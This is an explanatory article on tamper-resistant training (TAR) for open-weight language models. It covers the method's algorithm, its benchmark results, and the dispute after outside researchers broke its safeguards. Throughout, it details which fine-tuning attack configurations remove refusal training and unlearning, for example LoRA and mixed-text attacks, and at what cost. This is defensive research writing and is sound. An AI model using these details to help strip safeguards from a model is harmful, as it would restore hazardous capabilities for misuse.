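# Tamper-resistant training (TAR): the released checkpoints and the dispute over fine-tuning attacks

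## Open-weight models, fine-tuning attacks and the release of TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a method for training large language models whose weights anyone can download, so that a safeguard keeps working after someone tries to train it away. A team led by the research group Lapis Labs and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the method in August 2024, along with trained models and code. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reported that attackers could not remove the safeguard even with hundreds of steps of further training. Within months, other researchers recovered most of the restricted knowledge by changing details of the attack. The developers had meanwhile found a fault in their training data and trained a second model. They later revised the paper and narrowed its claims.

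### Open weights

The weights of a language model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can publish them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls models "open-weight" if their weights are publicly available. It distinguishes this from "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Publishing the weights lets users run the model on their own machines without sending confidential text to a third party. It also lets a group with little money adapt the model to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

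Developers also lose their usual means of control when they release a model's weights. A company that serves a closed model sees the requests, can check who its customers are, and can place a filter between the model and the user. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that little of this carries over to open-weight models, because people run them out of the developer's sight and can switch off any filter that came with them.

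The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, which stops many casual users, but the copies on private disks remain.

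These limits matter more because open models are capable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the proprietary frontier by only several months. A safeguard for such a model has to be built into the weights themselves and work even against someone who can change them.

### How fine-tuning removes a safeguard

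Developers already build safeguards into a model's weights. In refusal training, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until a refusal becomes its most probable answer. In unlearning, they alter the weights so that the model loses, or appears to lose, knowledge of a chosen subject.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a modest amount of text. At each step the training program feeds the model a batch of passages and measures how badly it predicts each next word. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how that error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts the weights so that the error falls. In its simplest form the update is

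θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. People do this every day for harmless reasons. A fine-tuning attack is the same procedure with a different aim. Against refusal training, the attacker might use harmful requests with compliant answers; against unlearning, text on the subject that the developer tried to remove.

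Fine-tuning can quickly remove ordinary safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's large model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly one hundred examples. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has also consistently undone state-of-the-art unlearning methods within dozens of steps.

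In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested their method for making models unlearn hazardous knowledge. On a four-choice biosecurity test, where guessing earns 25%, a seven-billion-parameter model's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.5 points. But when they fine-tuned another unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that their method does not stop people from restoring hazardous knowledge once a model's weights are open.

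A little fine-tuning can undo safeguards because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long and expensive first phase on trillions of words or word fragments, and later training tends to suppress that knowledge without erasing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites work in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model a subject such as virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

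An attacker with enough data and computing power can always defeat a safeguard by retraining the model, so a safeguard can only increase the resources an attack requires. Casper and colleagues doubt that this is much of an obstacle at present. They argue that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether the need to find suitable training text would deter many attackers.

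### The parts of an attack configuration

An attack configuration is the full set of choices that define a fine-tuning attack, so two attacks on the same model can differ considerably even if both train it for 1,000 steps on biology text. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) describes several configurations that TAR's developers had used. In one, the attacker updates every weight in the model, training on a collection of biology passages for 1,000 steps with the AdamW optimizer, a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 passages.

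The learning rate is the ηₜ of the formula above. A rate that is too small barely changes the model in the time available, while one that is too large makes the updates overshoot and can wreck the model's general ability along with its safeguard. The rate can change during a run, following a rule called the schedule. Many schedules begin with a warmup, a gradual rise from near zero, because the first gradients of a run are often large and erratic. Another of the developers' attacks used a linear warmup of 30 steps, so the rate at the third step was about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the full value it reached at step 30 and then kept. Other schedules lower the rate again towards the end, often along a cosine curve.

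The optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into weight updates. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. The number of steps multiplied by the batch size gives the amount of text used in training, so 1,000 steps with 64 passages each use 64,000 passages. Tamirisa and colleagues collected 7,558 passages for the biology set, so a run of this length repeats the same material several times.

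Fine-tuning involves chance because training programs usually shuffle the passages into an order determined by a number called the random seed. Changing the seed changes the order and produces a slightly different final model. If the experimenter turns shuffling off, repeating the attack may reproduce the same run. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can try many seeds and keep the best result, so a single failed run is weak evidence that the safeguard is sound.

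The last choice is which weights to train. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all of them, which takes a lot of expensive memory for a model with eight billion weights. LoRA, the best-known of the cheaper methods, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. Papers often classify LoRA as parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT).

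Nobody can test every combination of fine-tuning settings. Five options for each of seven choices (data, learning rate, schedule, optimizer, steps, batch size and trained weights) give 78,125 attacks, not counting different random seeds. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and add that researchers do not yet know which configurations a proper stress test needs.

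### WMDP-Bio, MMLU and how to read a score

TAR's developers and their critics both measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that Li and colleagues published in March 2024. Their paper describes 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, including 1,520 in the biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio. Tamirisa and colleagues used a version with 3,668 questions in total. The test program presents each question with its four answers and records the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability.

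The questions are called a "proxy" because they cover knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of dangerous knowledge. A public list of questions about the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers, so Li and colleagues avoided them. To check that the proxy works, they tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

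The TAR dispute centres on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, trained to follow instructions. Tamirisa and colleagues measured its score on WMDP-Bio at 70.5% without any added safeguard. Guessing gives 25%, so the useful range runs from 25% to about 70%. A score of 50% after an attack means the attacker has recovered (50 − 25) / (70.5 − 25), or about 55%, of the gap between guessing and the unprotected model. Small differences near 25% mean little, because luck alone can move a guesser's score on 1,520 questions by up to about two points.

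A WMDP score is only indirect evidence of how dangerous a model is. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to use that knowledge. They acknowledge, however, that a low-scoring model may hold knowledge that does not show in its answers. For an open-weight model, the more informative number is post-attack accuracy, the WMDP score after somebody has fine-tuned the model to bring the knowledge back. A low post-attack score means that the safeguard withstood the attack.

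A safeguard must also leave the rest of the model intact. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that a developer could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. They therefore report a second score on MMLU, a question-answering test that covers 57 subjects, leaving out those closest to the restricted field. The unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 67.3% on the remaining subjects.

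Developers use two sets of text during training. The forget set contains the knowledge the safeguard should suppress, and the retain set is the text on which the model should keep its ability. In the TAR paper's results, the "Forget" score is accuracy on WMDP and the "Retain" score is accuracy on the reduced MMLU.

### From self-destructing models to the dispute over TAR

Training a model to resist fine-tuning predates TAR. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the weights so that the simulated attacker did badly. This is an application of meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will behave after more training. In a small experiment, they kept a tiny language model from learning to identify people's gender from short biographies, while it could still classify their professions. TAR applies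 this approach to an eight-billion-parameter chat model and uses a different measure of the attacker's failure.

The events that followed fit into less than a year:

- In August 2024 the developers published the TAR paper. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *tamper-resistance*, the project's code repository, date the release of the code and the first checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) to 7 August. The biosecurity checkpoint from this release is TAR-Bio-v1.
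- On 14 October 2024 they released a second biosecurity checkpoint, TAR-Bio-v2, after finding contaminated data in their retain set, and asked others to use it for evaluations.
- In December 2024 Qi and colleagues, a group from Princeton University and Google that included Henderson, published a re-evaluation of both checkpoints and reported that small changes to the attacks could defeat the safeguard. At the developers' request they took most of their results from TAR-Bio-v2.
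- In early 2025 the developers' revised paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

This sequence may mean that TAR failed at what its developers built it to do, or that they defined the threat model too loosely for anyone to tell which attacks TAR was supposed to withstand. A threat model states what an attacker can do, with what resources, and what counts as success.

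## How TAR trains a model to resist fine-tuning

TAR prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training, so what the safeguard can withstand depends heavily on which attacks are simulated. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist fine-tuning. A training program then repeatedly attacks the model, measures how much of the safeguard remains, and adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack works less well. Mantas Mazeika, who presented the method for Tamirisa and colleagues in October 2024, described this second stage as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs.

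### Random Mapping, the initial safeguard

The developers designed their own initial safeguard for restricted knowledge, called Random Mapping, which works on the model's hidden states. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers with 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, and the model uses the final vectors to predict the next token. The hidden states are the vectors after each layer.

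Random Mapping trains the model to turn the hidden states of forget-set text into noise. Tamirisa and colleagues assign a fixed random vector to each token by means of a hash, a function that always returns the same output for the same input. They then look for weights θ that minimize

E[1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))|] + L_LM(retain set)

where x is a passage from the forget set, h(x) stands for its hidden states, r(x) for the assigned random vectors, and E for the average over passages. The cosine measures how closely two vectors line up, so the first term reaches zero when each hidden state lies along the same line as its random vector. The second term, L_LM, is the ordinary error in predicting the next token, measured on the retain set. It keeps the rest of the model working.

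The noise is damaging because models normally give related words related vectors, and later layers depend on those relations. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries are almost perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 1/64. If the mapping succeeds, the vectors for "virus" and "capsid" in a biology passage are no more similar than those for any other pair of words.

### The attack loop and the full objective

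The second stage consists of an inner loop, which plays the attacker, inside an outer loop, which plays the developer. Each pass through the outer loop goes as follows:

1. The program picks a simulated attacker from a fixed set and fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps in that attacker's manner.
2. At points along the way, it runs a separate batch of forget-set text through the partly attacked model and computes a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the safeguard has held.
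3. It averages the gradients of this loss over those points.
4. It returns to the weights from before the attack and computes the gradient of a second loss on retain-set text.
5. It adds the two gradients, each multiplied by its own weight, and uses the sum to update the starting weights.

The program discards the attacked weights and keeps only the updated starting point. For the biosecurity model, the developers repeated this 750 times. The full objective is to find the θ that minimizes

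λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights a simulated attacker reaches from θ, L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, and E is the average over simulated attackers. The two λs balance resistance against general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues used λ_TR = 4 and λ_retain = 1 for restricted knowledge.

The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²]

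The retain loss has two terms. The first is the error in predicting the next token on retain-set passages x. The second is the squared distance between the model's hidden states on those passages and the hidden states of a fixed reference model. It penalizes changes in how the model represents harmless text, even changes that do not yet affect its predictions. The equation uses the model produced by Random Mapping as the reference, but the step-by-step listing of the algorithm uses the original model.

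This objective has no term for how the released model answers forget-set questions before an attack, so the initial safeguard has to handle those. It also has no term for general ability after an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model scores poorly on harmless subjects too. They regard this as the attacker's problem, but it also affects honest users, who could ruin their own model if some forget-set material slipped into their training data.

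### Why the loss maximizes entropy

The attacker tries to lower the model's cross-entropy on forget-set text. For a single token, cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An obvious way to oppose the attacker is to train for the highest possible cross-entropy after the attack, as Henderson and colleagues did in earlier work on self-destructing models.

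TAR's developers found two faults with this approach. Cross-entropy has no upper limit: a probability of one in a billion gives a loss of 20.7, a smaller probability gives more, and training that pursues ever higher values can become unstable. The developers also saw that the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low. A safeguard of that kind only delays the attacker briefly. (Outside researchers later measured an early spike in the attacker's loss on TAR models too.)

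They therefore chose to maximize entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and L_TR is −H, averaged over the tokens in the batch. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the entropy H is highest when each has a probability of 1/128,256. This maximum is log(128,256), or about 11.76 with natural logarithms. The attacker's cross-entropy is then also about 11.76 at every position, whichever token is correct, because the model gives all tokens the same probability.

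The developers wanted to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value "rather than simply raise its y-intercept". They report that with the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout its 64-step path. The effect also lasted beyond 64 steps. In one 1,000-step attack on a finished model, the entropy of the model's predictions stayed close to its maximum for roughly the first 200 steps.

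The evidence that the entropy loss works better than cross-entropy is empirical, and the reason is less clear. The developers capped the cross-entropy when they compared the two losses, so its lack of an upper limit cannot fully explain the difference. They also adapted Henderson and colleagues' method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with a cap, and attacked the resulting model. It scored 50.6% on WMDP-Bio after the attacks, compared with 35.2% for the TAR model, and had lost more general ability before them.

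### A shortcut in the gradient

The update to the starting weights depends on how a small change in them would alter the loss at the end of the attack. Calculating this exactly requires differentiating through every step the attacker took, because each step depends on the weights that the previous one produced. With eight billion weights and 64 steps, this is impractical.

The developers use an approximation called a straight-through estimator. They write the result of an attack as

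attack(θ) = θ + attack′(θ)

where attack′(θ) is the total displacement of the weights, and they treat this displacement as a constant. Moving the starting point then moves the end point by exactly the same amount, so the program can compute a gradient at the end point and apply it directly to the start. First-order versions of MAML, a well-known meta-learning method, rely on the same simplification.

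A toy case with a single weight w illustrates what the shortcut leaves out. (The numbers are for illustration and do not come from TAR.) Suppose the attacker's loss is (w − 1)², so that the attacker wants to bring w to 1, and suppose w starts at 0. The gradient there is 2(0 − 1) = −2. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to

w′ = 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2

Let the defender's loss be the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, −(w′ − 1)². Its gradient at the end point, w′ = 0.2, is −2(0.2 − 1) = 1.6, and the straight-through method uses this value as the gradient with respect to w. The exact chain rule multiplies it by the rate at which w′ changes with w. Since w′ = w − 0.1 × 2(w − 1), that rate is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the exact gradient is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. Both gradients are positive, so gradient descent lowers w, away from the attacker's target, but the straight-through method overstates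 the slope by 25%.

The missing factor in this example is 1 − 2η, where η is the attacker's learning rate. At a rate of 0.01 the factor is 0.98, and the shortcut is nearly exact. At 0.4 it is 0.2, and above 0.5 it is negative, so the shortcut pushes the defender in the wrong direction. The factors multiply from step to step, so ten steps at a rate of 0.1 leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. In a real model the factor is a huge matrix that reflects the curvature of the attacker's loss, and the AdamW optimizer complicates it further.

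*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a later defense called PATCHER, gives an upper bound for the error of this kind of shortcut. If σ is the size of the error relative to the true gradient, then for small learning rates

σ ≤ η(M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)) + terms in η² and higher

T_test is the number of steps in the real attack, and T_train is the number in the simulated one. M₋ and M₊ are bounds on how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G is a bound on the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The toy case has M₋ = 2 and one step in both attacks, so the leading term is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. The actual error was 0.25, and the higher-order terms account for the other 0.05.

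According to this bound, simulating a longer attack reduces the error from the mismatch between 64 steps in training and, say, 500 in a real attack. It does not reduce the first term, which grows with the attacker's learning rate and the length of the real attack. The bound is only weak evidence against TAR, because it assumes plain gradient descent and a real attacker who uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one. The true error could also be much smaller than the upper bound. Still, the bound gives a reason to expect weaker protection against attacks that are longer or use larger steps, which experiments can test.

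### The simulated biosecurity attackers

The biosecurity model trained against six simulated attackers. All of them ran for 64 steps with the AdamW optimizer and batches of 64 passages, updated every weight in the model, and used the full learning rate from the first step, without warmup. They differed in two respects. The learning rate was either 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the data came from one of three set-ups:

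- biology passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, which the developers selected with the help of a language model
- the Camel AI Biology dataset
- retain-set text followed by forget-set text

The chemistry model was trained against a somewhat wider set of nine attackers, including some that used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and some that trained only on retain-set text.

The developers added the third data set-up after attacks of that type had broken earlier versions of the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained without simulating these attacks scored 58.7% on WMDP-Bio after two 500-step attacks of the same type. The attacks had recovered about three quarters of the gap between guessing and the unprotected model's score. Including such attacks in training lowered the score to 29.7%. It also lowered the average score across all 26 attacks in the revised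 paper's test suite from 44.9% to 35.2%.

The developers take this as evidence that they can patch specific weaknesses, and the results support this. But the same experiment shows that TAR can do badly against a type of attack that the training left out. The unpatched model had trained against four attackers that used biology text, but that did not protect it from an attacker who mixed in harmless text.

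### Reusing one attack path, and the hardware

In its general form, the algorithm draws K separate attacks for every update of the starting weights. Running them separately would take a lot of compute, since one attack of each length from 1 to 64 steps would add up to 2,080 attacker steps per update.

The developers avoid most of this computation by running one 64-step attack and treating points along its path as attacks of different lengths. The weights after four steps, for instance, are the result of a four-step attack. They suggest measuring the loss at, for example, every fourth step, which gives 16 points. These attacks are not independent, since they share data and early steps. The program uses the same batch of forget-set text at every point to keep the comparison consistent.

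With 64 attacker steps in each of 750 updates, training takes 48,000 attacker steps, 48 times as many as a single 1,000-step attack. The developers used eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each and split the model, its gradients and the optimizer's data among them. Each simulated attacker needs a fresh optimizer with its own running averages, and the outer loop keeps another set, so the program moves the outer optimizer's data to the computer's ordinary memory before an attack starts. It also computes the gradient at each point of the path separately and adds it to a running total, because holding the intermediate results for all points at once would take too much memory. The straight-through shortcut makes this possible, since each gradient applies to the starting weights without further calculation.

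*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* compares the time and memory that several defenses need. TAR took 2.5 hours and 70.6 gigabytes, while ordinary fine-tuning took 1 hour and 35.0 gigabytes. The larger problem is that TAR simulates a fresh attack for every update, so the computation it needs rises quickly as attacks get longer. PATCHER instead runs a 300-step attack, saves the total change in the weights, and reuses it for up to 1,000 updates.

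### The refusal variant

The same two loops can also protect a model's refusals of harmful requests. The simulated attackers fine-tune the model for 64 steps on harmful answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Because the model should still produce a coherent refusal after the attack, the developers replace the maximum-entropy goal with the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They compute this loss during the simulated attack on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. The loss is low when the attacked model still favors the refusal.

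This version used 100 updates instead of 750, with λ_TR at 0.1. The developers then fine-tuned the model for another 100 steps on general instructions to restore some of its conversational ability.

### What each part contributes

To find out which parts of TAR matter, the developers trained versions of the biosecurity model with one part missing or changed. The revised paper gives these scores, in percent. The post-attack column is an average over the paper's test suite.

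| Version | MMLU before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Attack loop only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both stages, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both stages, λ_TR = 4 (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The attack loop accounts for nearly all of the resistance. Random Mapping alone lowers the model's accuracy to near the level of random guessing, but fine-tuning then restores about 80% of the lost accuracy. With the attack loop added, fine-tuning brings accuracy back up to only 35.2%.

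Leaving out Random Mapping makes almost no difference to the score after an attack, but before an attack the model without it still answers 47.3% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning then lowers its score to 35.5%, so the attack makes the model worse at the subject the attacker wants it to learn. One would expect this from an objective that concerns forget-set predictions only after an attack.

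Tamirisa and colleagues drew a different conclusion in an earlier, 2024 version of the paper. In that version, the model without Random Mapping scored 46.9% after attacks and the full model scored 31.3%, and they described this initial safeguard as important for strong tamper-resistance. In the revised paper, they credit it only with the low score before an attack. The earlier attacks ran for 1,000 steps or more, while the revised paper concentrates on 500-step attacks, which may explain why the gap disappeared. If so, Random Mapping could still help against longer attacks.

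Another weakness of the comparison is that the developers retrained the full model on a cleaned retain set but probably only repeated the attacks on the three altered versions. The full model's scores changed after retraining, whereas the altered versions have exactly the same pre-attack scores in the 2024 text and the revised paper. Differences of a few points may therefore come partly from the training data, but this doesn't explain the large effect of the attack loop.

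In the revised paper, raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 lowers the post-attack score by 4.7 points and MMLU by 7.8 points. The caption still describes an improvement of nearly 10%, which matches the 2024 post-attack scores of 40.8% and 31.3% but not the revised ones. The revised numbers make the stronger setting much less attractive. The 2024 version also tested removing the hidden-state term from the retain loss. MMLU fell from 54.9% to 49.6% and the post-attack score rose from 31.3% to 38.7%, so the term improved both results.

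In the last of these experiments, the developers trained models with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps, then ran a 1,000-step attack on each using biology text that the training had not included. In each case the attacker's loss stayed high for a while before it dropped, and longer simulated attacks kept it higher for longer. The developers chose 64 steps to balance resistance against the amount of computation. The experiment measured the attacker's loss, not WMDP scores, and the developers note that a falling loss often, but not always, means the knowledge has returned.

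The PATCHER method showed a similar pattern. Its resistance improved quickly as its developers lengthened the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps, and then the gains tapered off. They suggest that because the real attacker's data differ from the data in the simulation, the weights follow a different path, which a longer simulation cannot correct.

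## The developers' own tests of TAR in 2024

TAR's developers trained their biosecurity model against six simulated attackers and then tested it with 28 attacks, most of which ran about sixteen times as long as the simulated ones. They published the results in August 2024 as evidence that attackers could not remove the safeguard even with thousands of steps of fine-tuning. On average, TAR resisted the attacks far better than the unlearning methods they compared it with, but two of the 28 attacks broke it. Critics later argued that these two failures mattered more than the average result.

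### The 28 attacks

In an appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues list the full configuration of every attack. The biosecurity attacks fall into four groups according to the text they used:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Attacks | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Biology passages from the Pile (forget set) | 20 | 1,000 |
| WMDP's own biosecurity text, kept out of TAR training | 4 | 1,000 or 5,000 |
| Retain-set text only | 2 | 1,000 |
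| Forget-set and retain-set text, one after the other | 2 | 1,000 |

Only two attacks ran for 5,000 steps. Both used the WMDP text, and they differed only in learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵). The text has 598,933 passages, so an attack of 5,000 steps with batches of 64 can cover just over half of them without needing to repeat any. These tests were demanding, but the developers' statement that TAR resists attacks of up to 5,000 steps is based on only these two configurations.

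The 20 attacks on Pile text started from AdamW, a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵, and batches of 64 passages. The developers then changed one setting at a time. They tried three other optimizers, batches of 32 and 128, a lower learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a 30-step warmup, and SGDR, a schedule that lowers the rate along a cosine curve and then resets it. Two attacks used LoRA. This approach makes it easier to see which settings matter, but it leaves most combinations untested. None of the 28 attacks had a warmup longer than 30 steps, and 26 used one of the two learning rates that the simulated attackers had used in training.

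The developers ran 24 attacks for chemistry and 24 for cybersecurity. They left out the four attacks on unseen text because they could not obtain held-out data of equal quality, so none of the attacks they ran in these two areas went beyond 1,000 steps.

The developers chose many of the attacks early in the project and added others when they found ones that broke intermediate versions of TAR. These additions made the tests harder. But the developers also tested TAR against some of the same attacks while developing it, so the final scores probably overstate its resistance to attacks that nobody had yet tried.

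### Average scores on restricted knowledge

The August 2024 paper gives these scores, in percent. The last column is the average over all attacks on the subject.

| Subject and model | MMLU | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, unprotected | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 57.7 |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Chemistry, unprotected | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
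| Chemistry, TAR | 57.9 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| Cybersecurity, unprotected | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 55.8 | 26.3 | 29.5 |

RMU is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test. Before an attack, it hides biosecurity knowledge nearly as well as TAR. After an attack, RMU's average score regains 72% of the gap between guessing and the unprotected model's score, compared with 14% for TAR. Two simpler unlearning methods that the developers wrote for comparison did about as badly as RMU, with average scores of 57.2% and 60.1%.

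In chemistry, the average score after an attack was slightly lower than before. In cybersecurity, attackers recovered about a fifth of the gap. By the developers' count, TAR withstood 23 of the 24 chemistry attacks and 21 of the 24 cybersecurity attacks. The unprotected model scores lower on these two subjects than on biosecurity, so the scale is half as long and a difference of a few points matters more.

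The individual biosecurity results were less regular than the average suggests. Qi and colleagues relay the developers' scores for three of the attacks on Pile text, all at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The plain configuration raised the model's score to about 45%, while attacks with batches of 32 or a 30-step warmup left it near 25%. The plain configuration was one of the six attackers simulated in TAR's training, run for 1,000 steps instead of 64. TAR therefore partly failed against a longer version of an attack it was trained on, yet held against two close variants it was not trained on. It is unclear why halving the batch size would reduce the attack's effect by 20 points. One possible explanation is chance variation between runs, which outside researchers later measured by repeating the attacks.

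### The cost to the model

The biosecurity safeguard lowered the model's MMLU score from 67.3% to 54.9%, a loss of 12.4 points, or 29% of what the unprotected model scores above guessing. RMU lowered the score by 1.5 points. In the caption of their summary chart, the developers describe TAR as far more resistant than earlier methods "at similar levels of general capability", which understates the gap of about 11 points between TAR and RMU.

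The loss of general knowledge matters to the comparison because a badly damaged model resists fine-tuning easily. The developers adapted SOPHON, a method for small image models, to Llama-3-8B. The resulting model averaged 32.1% on WMDP-Bio after attacks, almost as good a result as TAR's, but it scored only 27.2% on MMLU, close to guessing. TAR's model kept much more of its ability. Still, it lost 12 points on MMLU while RMU's lost less than two, so the comparison between them is not ideal. The developers did not report how RMU would do if its MMLU score were reduced to match TAR's.

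The developers checked whether people could still adapt the protected models for ordinary purposes. They fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics text for 800 steps, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2% while its WMDP-Bio score stayed at 24.0%. For the cybersecurity model, economics accuracy rose from 56.8% to 62.2% and the WMDP score from 26.3% to 27.5%. This is good evidence that TAR does not block fine-tuning altogether, but the test was mild, because economics is far from either restricted subject and the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower rate in most of the attacks.

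### A weak result on refusals

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals of harmful requests. The developers ran five fine-tuning attacks on the refusal version, each using 541 chats in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. Each attack went through the chats ten times in batches of 32, which took about 170 steps, far fewer than the attacks on restricted knowledge. They then tested the model with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, from the HarmBench collection.

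After the attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of the test prompts on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (The main text gives TAR's figure as 61.7%, but both tables have 63.9%.) Before any attack, the TAR model gave harmful answers more often than the ordinary model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

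TAR still did better after attacks than the three other defenses in the comparison. One of them, Representation Rerouting, let through only 1.4% of jailbreaks before an attack but 84.8% afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritize the score before an attack, and suggest adding tamper-resistance training to a stronger initial safeguard such as Representation Rerouting. But releasing the TAR refusal model would have doubled the number of successful jailbreaks by people who never change the weights, while lowering the success rate by 8.6 percentage points for people who do. Qi and colleagues considered the benefit marginal and tested only the restricted-knowledge version.

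### LoRA and targeted patching

Both LoRA attacks on the biosecurity model broke the safeguard. They used the plain configuration, but with rank-16 LoRA matrices instead of full-parameter fine-tuning. TAR's simulated attackers had used only full-parameter fine-tuning.

The developers disclosed the failure in their analysis of the results, but not in the abstract. Qi and colleagues, who reproduced it, point out that the developers did not emphasize it in their security claims. They argue that the result could count as a security failure if attackers can be expected to use LoRA. Attackers have good reason to use it. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a framework for testing safeguards against tampering, lists LoRA among the methods that reduce the computing resources such attacks need. So the two attacks that broke TAR were also among the easiest in the suite to run with little hardware.

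Tamirisa and colleagues thought that later work could easily fix weaknesses of this kind, because they had already fixed one by adding to TAR's training a simulated attack that combined retain-set and forget-set text. The test version of that attack ran for 1,000 steps, using forget-set text for the first 40% and retain-set text for the rest. The simulated version started with retain-set text and switched to forget-set text at a random point, on average about two thirds of the way through.

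They call this targeted patching, and in the August 2024 tests it made an even larger difference than in the revised ones:

| Simulated attackers in training | Mixed-text attack | Average of all 28 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mixed-text attacker | 63.9 | 50.2 |
| With the mixed-text attacker | 24.7 | 31.3 |

The scores are WMDP-Bio accuracy after an attack, in percent, and the middle column is for a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The patch worked even though the tested attack was much longer and used the two kinds of text in the opposite order. It also helped against attacks it did not target. Only two of the 28 attacks mixed the two kinds of text. If accuracy fell by 39.2 points on both, they account for 2.8 points of the 18.9-point drop in the average, and the other 16 points came from other kinds of attack. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that TAR can generalize beyond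 the attacks used in training.

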